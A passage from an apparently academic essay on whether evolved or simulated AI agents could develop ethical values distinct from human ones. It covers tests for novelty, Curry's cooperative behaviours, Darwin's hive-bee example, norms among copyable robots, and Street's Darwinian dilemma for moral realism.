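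This deals well with the first objection but less well with the second. Whether a robot feels anything could matter even if we can't find out. The five tests can't settle the question, since a robot without feelings might pass them all.

### Ethics as whatever maintains a society

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defines ethics in terms of the society instead of the individual, as the entire set of behaviours that maintains a society, including those that distinguish it from others. Taken literally, this definition means that a beehive has an ethics. Davenport similarly holds that moral behaviour concerns only social well-being, whatever the members of the society are made of.

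Experimenters could easily apply this definition by removing a behaviour and seeing whether the society survives. Feeding the young would count as ethical in Spronck and Berendsen's world, because societies died out without it. But free riding might count too. Bryson describes yeast in which some cells make digestive enzymes that help their neighbours, while others use the enzymes without making any. The species uses its food most efficiently when it contains both.

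Bryson also accepts that, by her definition, the Nazis had an elaborate ethics. We can still judge one society against another, but we have to name the standard, such as equality. We can therefore use the definition to describe what holds a simulated society together, but not to decide which evolved behaviours are worth adopting.

Bryson and Gudmunsen also disagree about what makes something a moral agent. For Gudmunsen, it depends on properties that an agent either has or lacks. Bryson counts anything that a society holds responsible for its actions as a moral agent, so people can decide whether robots qualify. She thinks people should hold owners, operators or manufacturers responsible rather than the robots themselves.

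### Three conditions for an AI's own ethics

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when an AI would have an ethics of its own, as distinct from one that its engineers had given it. Lu proposes three conditions:

- Moral reasoning: the AI can work out which principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that people supply.
- Moral intentionality: it intends to do right according to the principles it has worked out.
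- Moral reflection: it examines its principles and revises them when it finds inconsistencies.

Lu defines all three conditions by what a system can do and leaves open whether full moral responsibility also requires consciousness. The conditions overlap with the tests of representation, new cases and revision, but they don't include enforcement. A solitary AI could therefore have ethics by Lu's definition without norms by Leibo's.

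Lu's conditions also depend less than Gudmunsen's on where an agent comes from. If an engineer wrote a robot's program from scratch and it was identical to an evolved robot's, the two robots would reason and revise their principles in the same way, so it seems that either both or neither would meet Lu's conditions. Gudmunsen could count the evolved robot as autonomous but not the designed one.

To support the proposal, Lu compares two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on rapid search and human-designed rules for evaluating positions. AlphaGo and its successors discovered strategies for the board game Go that professional players then studied. Lu argues that it was reasonable to credit AlphaGo with insight into the game, and that an AI with similarly original moral conduct might deserve similar credit.

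AlphaGo found new ways to win, but people had chosen winning as its goal. A robot could likewise find a clever way to share chargers while valuing only its own deliveries. New behaviour is therefore not enough to show that an agent has a new value, and the experimenter would still need to test its motives.

Lu denies that current language models reason morally, because they produce judgments by predicting the next word and can't derive their own principles. The point about prediction fits poorly with a definition based on what a system can do. Under that definition, researchers should test whether a model can derive and defend principles that aren't in its instructions, however it produces its words.

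### Where the experiments stand

The table lists the tests for which some of the main experiments provide at least partial evidence.

| Experiment | Tests with some evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Waibel and colleagues' foraging robots | Helping | Robots had no way to penalise one another |
| Wang and colleagues' reward networks | Helping | Agents valued others' earnings but had no shared rule |
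| Spronck and Berendsen's permanent bad reputations | Enforcement | Mostly thieves robbing other thieves |
| Köster and colleagues' berry taboos | Enforcement | Experimenters supplied the taboos and the reward for punishing |
| Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherers | Helping, enforcement, representation, new cases | People wrote the moral types |
| Vallinder and Hughes's written strategies | Helping, enforcement, representation | New agents rewrote strategies, but not necessarily because they found fault with them |

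The simple agents pass only the first one or two tests. The language-model agents come closer to passing the harder ones, but their models had learned from human writing about ethics before the experiments began.

It seems reasonable to call an evolved disposition an ethical value if the agent represents it, pursues it for its own sake and applies it to new cases, and if it concerns how others fare. The last condition is needed because a pointless taboo about berries could meet the other three. The agent need not revise the value, since people can hold a value without ever questioning it, though an agent that could never question its values would hardly be a full moral agent.

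In these experiments, no agents without prior access to human morality evolved an ethical value in this sense. Wang and colleagues came closest, because some of their agents found other players' earnings rewarding in themselves. But those agents valued only the earnings, so they could not have cared about a player who was poisoned, trapped or deceived without losing income.

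## Whether evolved values would differ from human ones

A later experiment might get further than Wang and colleagues did and produce courier robots with what everyone agrees is an ethical value, but it could still be one that people have held for thousands of years. If the robots cared about fairness, for example, we would learn something about how fairness arises but not gain a new ethical idea.

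### Three kinds of novelty

An evolved ethics could differ from human ethics by applying human values to new circumstances, ranking them differently, or including a basic value that people lack.

An old value can lead to a new rule in new circumstances. Suppose the hospital divides its spare charge equally among all robots, and the robots can copy themselves. Two robots would get half each. If one of them first makes nine copies of itself, it and its copies get ten of the eleven shares, or about 91 per cent. The fleet might evolve a rule against copying oneself before a share-out. No human society has needed that rule, but it protects fairness in much the same way as the rule against voting twice. An experimenter could check whether the rule comes from fairness by changing the share-out so that copies get nothing. If the robots stop objecting to copying but still object to other ways of taking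 two shares, they had objected to copying because it was unfair.

Evolved agents might share human values but rank them differently. A fleet of robots might value both its members' survival and their memories, as people do, yet let three robots be crushed in a lift shaft to save the memories of a fourth. Most people would save the three lives. An experimenter can measure this trade-off by varying the number of robots and the amount of memory at stake until the fleet's choice changes. She must also ensure that the three robots can't be restored from backups. If they could be, the fleet would lose very little by letting them be crushed, and might still rank lives and memories as people do.

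A new basic value is harder to imagine, but one could arise among robots that give way to whichever has the emptiest battery. Two robots with equal charge would get stuck at the charger, because the rule doesn't determine which goes first. Selection would favour robots that prevent ties, for instance by passing a little charge from one to the other. Over many generations, the robots might come to care about preventing ties for its own sake. They would give up deliveries to stop two strangers from having equal charge, penalise robots that left a pair equal, and keep doing both after the designer had fitted a tie-breaker. Some human societies have cared about rank, so the experimenter would have to check that the robots don't mind which of the two has more charge. If they don't mind, their value looks new, because no well-known human ethics holds that it is bad in itself for two people to be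 equally well off, whoever would otherwise come out ahead.

A value is novel in the strict sense if no known human ethics holds it and it doesn't follow from applying a known value to new circumstances. Only a new basic value meets this definition, but a new ranking of known values could matter more in practice. In a hospital, a fleet that put memories ahead of lives would be much more dangerous to people than one that valued keeping its batteries level.

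### The case for convergence

Beings that live together have to divide things, decide whom to trust, and avoid fighting over what another already holds. If each of these problems has one good solution, evolution should produce it whatever the beings are made of.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry turned this idea into a catalogue of seven cooperative behaviours: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting prior possession. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of these behaviours. They found 962, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. This looks more like an unusual ranking of familiar values, with bravery above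 respect for possession, than a foreign value.

The survey is good evidence that people share many values. It can't show why, because all 60 societies were made up of humans, who live only once and whose children need years of care. The agreement might come from social life in general or from being human.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) extends the argument to machines. Unrelated species can evolve similar traits in similar environments, as sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies. She suggests that some norms are likewise stable strategies that any sufficiently intelligent social being would probably adopt. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without it are prone to extinction. The argument requires only that the norms work, not that moral truths exist independently of us for an AI to discover as it would a theorem. Sekatskaya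 adds the condition that the agents must live in a society where cooperation remains mutually beneficial.

### Where the argument runs out

Social problems can have several stable solutions, whereas drag in water leaves only a few good shapes for a fast fish. Skyrms's populations, for example, settled either on equal shares of the cake or on lasting inequality. Isufi, Poje and colleagues (2022) note in *Prismal view of ethics* that the details of the environment determine which of the many stable outcomes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma a population reaches. Either generous players or extortioners may come to dominate it. Extortioners cooperate just often enough that their partners do best by giving in.

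Isufi and colleagues conclude that there are universal moral rules but no unified ethics. They find a rule of respect and cooperation among equals in societies ranging from slave-owning ancient Greece to modern republics, but these societies differ widely on who counts as an equal. A fleet of robots could fully agree with us that equals should be treated fairly, yet count only its own copies as equals.

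The argument doesn't apply to agents that don't need one another. Suppose a robot gains 2 units of charge a day by trading help with a weaker neighbour, and 3 by draining the neighbour's battery. If the neighbour can refuse to trade tomorrow, or other robots can retaliate, trading may be better in the long run. If nobody can stop or punish the robot and the neighbour recharges every night, draining is better every day. Few people could live like this for long, because even the strongest have to sleep and can't fight everyone at once, but a program with a thousand times its neighbours' computing power might be able to.

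An agent that can rewrite itself could also delete whatever moral sense it has. Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse to take it, even for a reward. She argues that an AI could likewise choose to keep its moral sense, provided that it wholeheartedly identified with its values and people gave it the rights of an agent.

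This is a reasonable account of why an agent might keep a value, but it doesn't help to predict which values the agent would have. A being that felt a duty to kill its brothers would refuse a pill that removed the feeling. For a value to last in an evolving population, nearly every agent would have to refuse to change it. If one agent in a thousand takes the pill, passes on the change, and leaves 5 per cent more successors in each generation than those that refuse, its descendants make up half the population after about 142 generations.

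### Darwin's bees and Ruse's extraterrestrials

The idea of a duty to kill one's brothers comes from Darwin's *The Descent of Man*. He argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and feel some sympathy. If it also had a good memory, it would remember times when it had followed a brief desire, such as hunger, against those lasting instincts, and feel dissatisfied. Language would let the group say how each member ought to act, and habit would strengthen obedience.

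The argument so far supports convergence, but Darwin thought that different animals would come to very different views of right and wrong. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Bees also pose a problem for Sekatskaya's example, because they regularly kill members of their own group and their colonies still do well.

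The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had killed infant girls, so he doubted that the bee's method would be milder. Frances Power Cobbe, a writer on ethics, complained that the example reversed the principles of social duty. Darwin answered that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

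His answer to Cobbe makes the bees a weaker example of a new basic value. If they kill their brothers because it serves the hive, they hold a familiar value in circumstances where acting on it means doing something terrible. We could test this by, for instance, giving the bees brothers that gathered food. If the bees then spared them, killing had only been a means of serving the hive. If they kept killing them even though this harmed the hive, and shamed any sister who refused, killing would have become a value in its own right.

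In *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays*, Thomas Henry Huxley noted another difference between the hive and human society: "Each bee has its duty and none has any rights." Human ethics also includes rights, which are claims that individuals can make against their community. A population of near-identical copies might evolve strong duties but no such rights.

The philosopher Michael Ruse considered the question for life beyond Earth in a 1985 essay, *Is rape wrong on Andromeda?* He had already described objective morality as a "collective illusion" in *Evolution and Morality* (Ruse, 1984). He argued that working out the likely return on every favour would take too much time and brainpower, so natural selection gave us a belief in right and wrong that gets us to cooperate without calculating. Some moral rules come from inherited biases. Children of siblings run a high risk of genetic illness,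 for example, so selection favoured people who felt revulsion at incest, and societies turned the revulsion into a prohibition. On this account, a species whose siblings could safely have children together would probably have no such taboo, however intelligent it was.

Ruse and Wilson, in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, criticise philosophers who treat ethical premises like mathematical propositions, as if they had nothing to do with human evolution. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, takes them to mean that an alien species could have a radically different morality, and that we could have too if our evolutionary past had differed in a few ways. Richards thinks a radically different morality is impossible. He agrees that morality comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that moral judgments are objective and bind everyone, and that we can't coherently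 conceive of a fundamentally different system.

Much of this disagreement depends on how abstractly one describes a value. The same bees can be described as following "kill your brothers", which is foreign to us, or "serve your community", which is in Curry's catalogue. Someone who chooses the description after seeing the result can make any evolved norm look familiar or new. It is better to use the description that correctly predicts what the agents will do when their circumstances change.

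### The conditions of digital life

All human moralities developed among beings who each have one body and one life, start out helpless, and live at about the same speed. Software agents needn't share any of these conditions. For each of Curry's seven behaviours, the table lists one way digital life could change the problem behind it.

| Behaviour | What digital life could change |
|---|---|
| Helping family | Copies are more closely related than any human family |
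| Helping one's group | Agents that merge have no need to coordinate |
| Returning favours | A debtor can copy itself, so it becomes unclear who owes the favour |
| Being brave | An agent with a recent backup risks very little |
| Deferring to superiors | An agent can become stronger overnight by getting more computing power |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | An agent can multiply its claims by copying itself |
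| Respecting prior possession | Taking a copy of some data leaves the owner with the original |

Backups would change how serious it is to destroy a robot. If the hospital saves every robot's memory at midnight, a robot destroyed at one in the morning loses an hour of memory, and one destroyed at eleven at night loses 23 hours. Destroying a robot would be closer to theft than to murder, and the most serious crime might be erasing its backups. People can easily understand this because they already judge a theft partly by how much the victim loses.

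Differences in thinking speed would affect patience and fairness. A robot that thinks a thousand times faster than its neighbours would do about six weeks of their thinking during an hour's wait at the charger, so queueing in order of arrival would be much harder on fast robots than on slow ones. The robots might come to consider it rude not to slow down around slower ones, much as people consider it rude to stride ahead of a friend who walks slowly.

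Merging has no such easy parallel. Two robots that quarrelled over a charger could settle it by becoming one robot with both sets of memories. Human ethics relies on individuals being separate, so that people can judge who made a promise, who agreed to something or who deserves punishment. If one of the two robots had promised a delivery to a third, the merged robot presumably owes it, although the other robot promised nothing. A population that merged often might care little about who did what, and might even come to think it wrong to stay separate after a quarrel. Merging is perhaps the most likely source of a new basic value, because it is so unlike anything human values developed to deal with.

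Robots that never raise helpless young might trade, punish cheats and keep agreements without feeling sympathy for anyone. Darwin thought that parental and filial affections were the basis of the social instincts, and that pleasure in company probably grew out of those affections. He predicted a conscience only for animals that have them, so his prediction wouldn't apply to a fleet of copied robots, which have adult skills from the start and need no parents.

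### Deleting oneself for a copy

Hamilton's rule (*rb* > *c*) predicts that selection will favour help between exact copies of an agent, where *r* = 1, whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses, whereas full siblings must gain more than twice what the helper loses.

Suppose a courier robot with a worn battery can expect to leave one more successor (*c* = 1). If it deletes itself, a copy takes over its charging slot and leaves 1.5 more successors than it otherwise would (*b* = 1.5). For copies, *r* = 1, so *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds *c*, and a readiness to delete oneself spreads. If a sibling takes the slot instead, *r* = 0.5 and *rb* is 0.75, so the readiness dies out unless *b* rises above 2.

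The prediction holds only if the copies compete with other lineages, because relatedness compares two agents with the population at large. If every robot in the hospital were identical, selection would have no variation to act on. The copies must also stay identical in the trait that makes them delete themselves. A mutant that benefited from other copies' deletions but never deleted itself would spread through the lineage, much as cancer cells multiply in a body whose other cells die on schedule. A lineage that relied on self-deletion would therefore benefit from checking its members for changes.

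Suppose the fleet evolves a norm that redundant copies should delete themselves promptly, and the other robots shun those that delay. People have long honoured soldiers and parents who died for others, but they usually see such a death as going beyond duty and expect it to achieve a great deal. Selection would favour self-sacrifice between copies even if the net gain were only 1 per cent.

Most of this difference could come from the circumstances. A person who dies loses everything, but a robot that was copied this morning loses only the memories formed since, so people wouldn't call its sacrifice heroic. How much the robot loses also depends on what personal identity consists in. Sekatskaya adapts to digital agents the view that someone survives as long as their psychological characteristics continue in the right way. A recent copy preserves nearly all of those characteristics, though it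 is debatable whether copying is the right way. On the rival view, that a person is a particular physical thing, the original dies even if a copy remains.

An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by giving one robot a month of memories that no copy shares, then offering its copies the same gain if it deletes itself. If it hesitates, or the others excuse it, the norm is ordinary generosity in a situation where the giver loses little. If it deletes itself just as readily and the others expect it to, the fleet ranks the lineage above any individual's continued existence, which some human armies and cults have come close to doing. The norm would be a new basic value only if the robots thought deletion was good even when nobody gained from it. Selection would normally remove such a value, since the benefit, *b*, would be zero.

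The norm would therefore most likely be a more extreme form of an old value, though most people could still find it repugnant. Human ethics usually lets a person refuse to die for a small benefit to others. The inequality *b* > *c* has no term for refusal, and selection could equally favour copies that forced a reluctant sister copy to comply.

### Machine ethics without a human model

Some researchers think that human ethics is the wrong place to start. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, short for Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic, argue that machine ethics shouldn't simulate human norms, because machines perceive and think differently from us. They propose that an agent should act to reduce uncertainty for everyone. Their measure is free energy, which is roughly how badly an agent's expectations fit what it observes. The agent picks the action with the lowest expected total, *G*:

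*G* = *F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*ₙ + *F*ₑ

Each numbered *F* is the expected free energy of one of the *n* agents, and *F*ₑ stands for uncertainty in the environment.

In Lerma and Peñaloza's example, an agent distributes water in a drought-stricken valley with two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. One plan gives 70 per cent to the first community, 30 per cent to the second and nothing to the sanctuary. The other gives each community 40 per cent and the sanctuary 20 per cent. The agent chooses the second plan if its *G* is lower, even if that conflicts with short-term obligations. They don't calculate *G* for either plan, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

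An agent that valued only predictability could favor a valley where everything has died, since such a valley is very predictable. The agent in the example avoids this because it also has preferences between outcomes, which can give weight to the communities' survival and the ecological balance. A separate rule can require that no community goes more than a day without water. People would choose those weights and write that rule for human reasons.

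If the data about the second community are very uncertain, the agent may reduce that community's priority in proportion. A village with broken sensors could then get less water because its need is uncertain. The agent can also send drones to collect more data, which most people would want it to do first. Putting well-measured needs ahead of poorly measured ones might count as an unusual ranking of values, but here it comes from the designers, not from evolution.

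Lerma and Peñaloza are right that a machine can behave well without copying human psychology, but defining "well" without borrowing from human ethics is much harder. They also want their agents to minimise harm, and harm is a central idea in human ethics.

### Could people recognise a foreign value?

People might not notice a truly foreign value. Asla (2017), in an article on what philosophers can learn from imagining extraterrestrials, argues that human bias is inescapable because people build their aliens out of human traits that might be universal. Asla still sees value in the exercise, since it can help us separate what is peculiar to humans from what any rational being might share, although Kant argued that we can't fully separate the two without meeting another rational species. Aliens could also fail to recognise human values. *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life and civilisation,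 suggests that a hive mentality couldn't recognise any morality of individual behaviour.

In an experiment, an engineer could mistake an unfamiliar value for a bug. If she saw robots passing small amounts of charge back and forth to keep their batteries from being equally charged, she would probably report a bug and fix it. She would be less likely to make this mistake if she tested whether the robots enforced the rule and applied it to new cases, because those tests don't depend on the rule's content.

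Those tests would reveal a norm or a value, but not whether it was ethical. The earlier definition also required an ethical value to concern how others fare, a requirement that comes from humans. This excludes, for example, the value held by a fleet whose members sacrifice themselves to keep the corridor tiles in a certain pattern. It seems best to keep the requirement and record such cases separately, in case people later decide the definition was too narrow.

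The requirement also suggests how far Richards may be right. If a system of rules had nothing in common with ours, we might have no grounds for calling it a morality. But robots that cared how others fared could still disagree with us about what counts as faring well, or about which distributions are bad. Valuing equal battery levels would be a small example.

### A procedure for judging novelty

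An experimenter who thinks that a population has evolved a new value could work through these steps, writing down the description of the value before she starts:

1. Test whether it meets the earlier definition of an ethical value at all.
2. Rule out recall by repeating the experiment with agents that haven't learned from human text.
3. Give the agents human conditions, with no copying, merging, backups or changes of speed. If their conduct becomes familiar, they were applying an old value to new circumstances.
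4. Try to predict their choices from a weighted mixture of known human values. If this works but needs unusual weights, they have a new ranking.
5. Ask historians, anthropologists and scholars of religion whether any human group has held the value.

The experts' answers also need checking, which the experimenter can do by mixing the evolved norm with 20 real but obscure human norms and describing them all as if robots followed them. If the experts say that six of the 20 occur in no human society, they have misjudged 30 per cent of the real norms, and their verdict on the evolved norm deserves only modest confidence.

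The conditions in the third step may also need time to take effect. Robots that inherited a value under digital conditions might keep it for a while in a world without copying, just as people still crave sugar now that it is plentiful. The experimenter should therefore test the original agents first and then let them evolve under the new conditions. If the value survives the first test but fades over the generations, the agents held it for its own sake, but it needed digital conditions to last.

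The table compares some of the regularities from earlier experiments with human conduct.

| Conduct | Human counterpart | In Curry's catalogue? |
|---|---|---|
| Robots shared food with their copies | Family loyalty | Yes |
| Bargainers on a grid demanded half the cake | Equal shares | Yes |
| Foragers robbed known thieves | Retaliation | Yes, as a form of reciprocity |
| Identical robots signalled the location of food | Helping one's group | Yes |
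| Simulated agents killed themselves when this helped others survive | Self-sacrifice | Yes, when it helps family or the group |
| Hunter-gatherers stopped hunting with agents that never shared | Shunning free riders | Yes |
| Agents punished the eating of a harmless berry | Food taboos | No |

None of these would count as a new value. Most fail at the first step because the agents had only a reflex or a fixed strategy. The hunter-gatherers came closer to having values, but they fail at the second step because they ran on a model trained on human text. The berry taboo doesn't match any of the seven behaviours in Curry's catalogue, yet people have forbidden harmless foods for thousands of years, so the experimenter shouldn't treat the catalogue as complete.

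This record only weakly supports convergence. The researchers mostly gave their agents human problems, such as finding food, dividing it and dealing with thieves. Some of the robots had exact copies, but none of the agents in the table could merge, restore themselves from backups or change how fast they lived.

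## What evolved values could add to human moral thought

An experiment might one day produce a new basic value, such as the courier robots' imagined belief that ties, in which two robots have equal charge, are bad in themselves. If the value passed every check for recall and novelty, people would have to decide what to do with it.

### Four uses for an unfamiliar norm

People could consider an evolved norm on its merits, as a candidate principle, without believing that the robots are wise. It would deserve the same consideration if a novelist had invented it, so it doesn't matter whether the robots had learned from human text. But an evolved norm has one advantage over an invented one, because a population has already lived by it for many generations without collapsing, at least in a simulated world.

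The norm could also be a counterexample to a claim that some other norm is universal. Robots that didn't value equality could refute the claim that every social being values it, though not the claim that every human society does. Many such claims are more cautious, like Sekatskaya's that sufficiently intelligent social beings would probably forbid killing within the group. A fleet of robots that routinely killed its spare copies would be evidence against this claim but wouldn't refute it, and a defender could reply that the robots weren't intelligent enough. Both sides should therefore agree on what counts as sufficiently intelligent before the experiment starts.

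A third use of evolved values is as evidence about why humans hold theirs. Zhou and colleagues built their hunter-gatherer society for this purpose, and they note that it lets them vary things traditional models can't represent, such as how much agents can say to one another. Such an experiment shows only what could have produced a value, not what did. If robots evolved sharing in a world without helpless young, then sharing doesn't require helpless young, but our ancestors may still have started sharing because of theirs.

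Finally, people could borrow rules for societies that include machines, though a rule that works among robots may fail when they share a space with people. Suppose the robots have evolved to let whoever needs the hospital lift for the shortest time go first, which keeps the average wait low. A robot needs the lift for 20 seconds and a porter pushing a bed needs it for 60. If a new robot arrives every 20 seconds, the porter never gets in. The problem couldn't have shown up in the simulation, where every user took about the same time.

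### What evolved and what ought to be done

None of these uses lets us infer that a norm is right because it evolved. An "is" doesn't imply an "ought", so getting from "robots that prevent ties leave more successors" to "robots ought to prevent ties" requires another premise. The obvious one is that agents ought to do whatever leaves more successors, but anyone who accepted that premise would also have to approve of the thefts in Spronck and Berendsen's foraging world.

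Natural evolution raises the same problem. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* points out that evolution gave people harmful biases as well as values such as justice. One example is the neglect of stepchildren. Some evolutionary psychologists explain it by arguing that raising another person's child brings no reproductive gain, though researchers dispute many findings of this kind.

The inference becomes reasonable with a different premise. Ties at the charger delay deliveries, delays harm patients, and we ought not to harm patients needlessly, so robots ought to prevent ties when patients are waiting. The experiment shows that ties delay deliveries, but the "ought" comes from human ethics. *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise separates scientific explanations of morality from philosophical questions about it, while arguing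 that work on each should inform the other.

### Gudmunsen's case for a view from outside

Gudmunsen thinks evolved agents could help make human moral thought more objective, as well as show which arrangements last. The argument starts from an ideal of objectivity that the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the view from nowhere. A person gets closer to it by comparing views with people who have different biases. Humans can't correct a bias they all share by comparing views only with each other, so Gudmunsen concludes that they need non-humans to compare views with. Extraterrestrials would probably be more useful, but we haven't encountered any, and artificial agents with a moral nature of their own could help in the meantime.

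Averaging human moral judgments with those of evolved robots could reduce a bias that all humans share, but it could also make the error larger. Suppose each person's judgment of how much more we owe our own children than strangers is the right answer, plus a bias common to all humans, plus a personal error. Averaging the judgments of 10,000 people shrinks the typical personal error to a hundredth of its size (1/√10,000) but leaves the common bias unchanged. If that bias is +4 points on some scale and a population of robots has a bias of −10, averaging the two gives −3, which is slightly better than +4. If the robots' bias is −20, the average is −8, which is worse. The main weakness of the idea is that people would see only the gap between the two judgments, and a gap of 14 points could mean that the robots are 14 points too low or that we are 14 points too high.

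Gudmunsen also cites research on cognitive diversity, or differences in how the members of a group think. In a computer model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, randomly chosen groups of problem-solvers did better than groups of the best individuals. The result depends on certain conditions, including that the problem is hard and that everyone is reasonably good at solving it. But when Katherine Williams and Charles O'Reilly reviewed eighty studies of demographic diversity in real teams, they found negative effects on performance. Gudmunsen suggests that diverse groups have an advantage but often fail to use it because their members come into conflict more.

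The model is also limited here because its problem-solvers all agree on which solution is better. People and robots could work together this way to find a faster system for sharing chargers. But if the robots think ties are bad in themselves, the group disagrees about its goal.

For disagreements about values, Gudmunsen relies on feminist philosophers of science, who argue that people with different values can expose assumptions a majority shares. One suggestion is that "insider-outsiders" make especially good critics. For example, a scientist from a group her field used to exclude knows the field well enough to identify its assumptions and has had experiences that show her where they fail.

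Evolved agents would find it hard to be both outsiders to human moral thought and able to follow its arguments. Robots that have never been exposed to human language are outsiders, but they couldn't follow a human moral argument or find the hidden assumption in it. Language-model agents can follow the argument, but they learned how from texts that contain our biases. An experimenter might do best to let agents evolve without human text, record what they value, and only then teach them about people.

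### Enlarging a sample of one

Gudmunsen expects a non-human morality to be useful in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. A central dispute in metaethics is about moral realism, and all the moral theories in that dispute come from humans. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) defines moral realism as the view that we should interpret moral language literally, that moral claims express beliefs, and that some moral truths exist independently of anyone's mind or language.

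Biology has a similar problem. Ray (1991), an early researcher in artificial life, complained that biologists had only one instance of life to study and so couldn't tell what is true of all life from what is peculiar to Earth. *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (Ray, 1994) proposed creating artificial life as the alternative to observing life on other planets. By the same reasoning, artificial societies could give moral philosophers more than one case to study.

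More cases would help show how common a norm is, since we learn very little about that from humans alone. If a norm arose in half of all possible social species, ten independent populations would all have it only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries. If an experimenter found it in all ten, it would probably arise in well over half of possible social species.

However, the populations must be independent. Mulgan's *The ethics of ET* makes this point about extraterrestrial life. If life had begun separately in two places within the tiny region we have explored, it would have to be very common, but life on Mars might have the same origin as ours, in which case it would not show that life is common. The same problem applies to language-model agents, because their morality has the same origin as ours. Unlike aliens, simulated populations exist because somebody decided to create them, so their existence is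 not evidence of how often moralities arise on their own.

Even a very common norm might not be true. *Could we find evidence for moral realism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to people who are certain that objective morality doesn't exist. It describes a thought experiment in which researchers simulate the brain of a fruit fly, whose 139,255 neurons scientists have mapped, and increase its intelligence to the human level or beyond. They would then do the same for an octopus and other animals, and might add AIs. If such different minds arrived at the same moral intuitions, this would be some evidence for those intuitions and for the existence of a moral truth. The essay acknowledges that it wouldn't be proof, since the minds might share a bias, perhaps because cooperation helps almost any being to survive.

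How much agreement should count depends on how likely it would be if there were no moral truths:

odds of realism after = odds before × P(agreement if realism is true) / P(agreement if realism is false)

Suppose someone gives moral realism a 20 per cent chance of being true, and robots then evolve to return favours. Returning favours benefits the robots whether or not realism is true, so she might put the probability of this result at 90 per cent if realism is true and 80 per cent if it is false. Her confidence in realism should rise only to about 22 per cent. If the robots instead evolved to make sacrifices for strangers who could never return the help, she might put the probabilities at 30 and 3 per cent, and her confidence should rise to about 71 per cent. But selection tends to remove such self-sacrificing norms, so an evolving population is most likely to agree with us on norms where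 agreement is the weakest evidence for realism.

Agents that reflect on their values might be an exception. Lu suggests that if universal moral truths exist, humans and AIs could reach some of the same conclusions from different starting points by testing their judgments against reasons and counterexamples. It would be more impressive if robots reasoned their way to caring about strangers even though selection had worked against it.

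Disagreement wouldn't settle the dispute either. Lu points out that one side could be mistaken, and Mulgan describes a naturalist position in which moral facts derive from a species' evolved nature, so aliens would have different ones. The experimenter's influence is another problem. One reader of the forum essay objected that anyone who can design minds can make them believe any ethics. The author suggested simulating millions of generations of evolution to reduce human influence, but someone would still have to design the world in which the minds evolved.

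### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism on the grounds that natural selection has influenced what people value. A creature that saw an action's danger to its life as a reason to do it would probably die early, and one that saw kinship as a reason for harm would attack its young, so both would leave few descendants. People tend instead to believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should return favours, much as theories of kin selection and reciprocity would predict.

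Street accepts that this influence is indirect. Selection acted on basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that another's help calls for help in return. Language, culture and reflection later turned such tendencies into moral judgments. But if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered judgments would presumably be very different too.

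Realists must explain how this influence relates to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever helped them reproduce, regardless of those truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. Most of our moral beliefs would then probably be false. A realist might answer that we can use reason to correct them. Street replies that we can assess a moral judgment only by relying on other moral judgments, which selection has also influenced.

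Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and evaluates it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is the adaptive link account, on which a belief such as "I should help those who have helped me" spread because it led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not it was true. The belief worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street prefers this account because it is clearer, explains more, and doesn't need to assume that independent moral truths exist.

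The adaptive link account is even harder to reject for the courier robots. With humans, we have to reconstruct what selection did. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* therefore examines the causal premise of arguments like Street's, which is that evolution explains our moral beliefs equally well whether or not they are true. With simulated robots, the experimenter has a complete record of selection. The program copies robots in proportion to their deliveries and doesn't refer to right and wrong. If the robots come to believe in returning favours, we can explain why without assuming that the belief is true. Their agreement with us may therefore show only that we evolved under similar pressures, just as two compasses may agree because the same magnet pulls both off north.

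### Two realist replies

Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists can accept the first horn of Street's dilemma if a particular normative claim is true, and the second if it is false. Either way, Street's argument adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

The claim that pain is bad shows how the first case might work. Selection made animals avoid pain because injuries killed them. If pain is bad, their human descendants ended up with a true belief, although nothing in the process detected its truth. This may entitle us to keep beliefs we already hold. It doesn't help with the robots' belief about ties, because we would need to know that belief was true before we could say selection had led them to the truth.

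*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed. If Artiga is right, natural selection could have made our ancestors sensitive to moral facts. Selection in a simulation could do the same for robots only if the simulated world contained moral facts. If those facts concern suffering, robots in a program with batteries and deliveries but nobody who can suffer have no moral facts to track.

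The dilemma is less of a threat to antirealists, who hold that moral truths depend on our attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. On this view, the robots' norm can still matter to us if thinking about it would change what we value.

### Weighing an evolved norm against our own judgments

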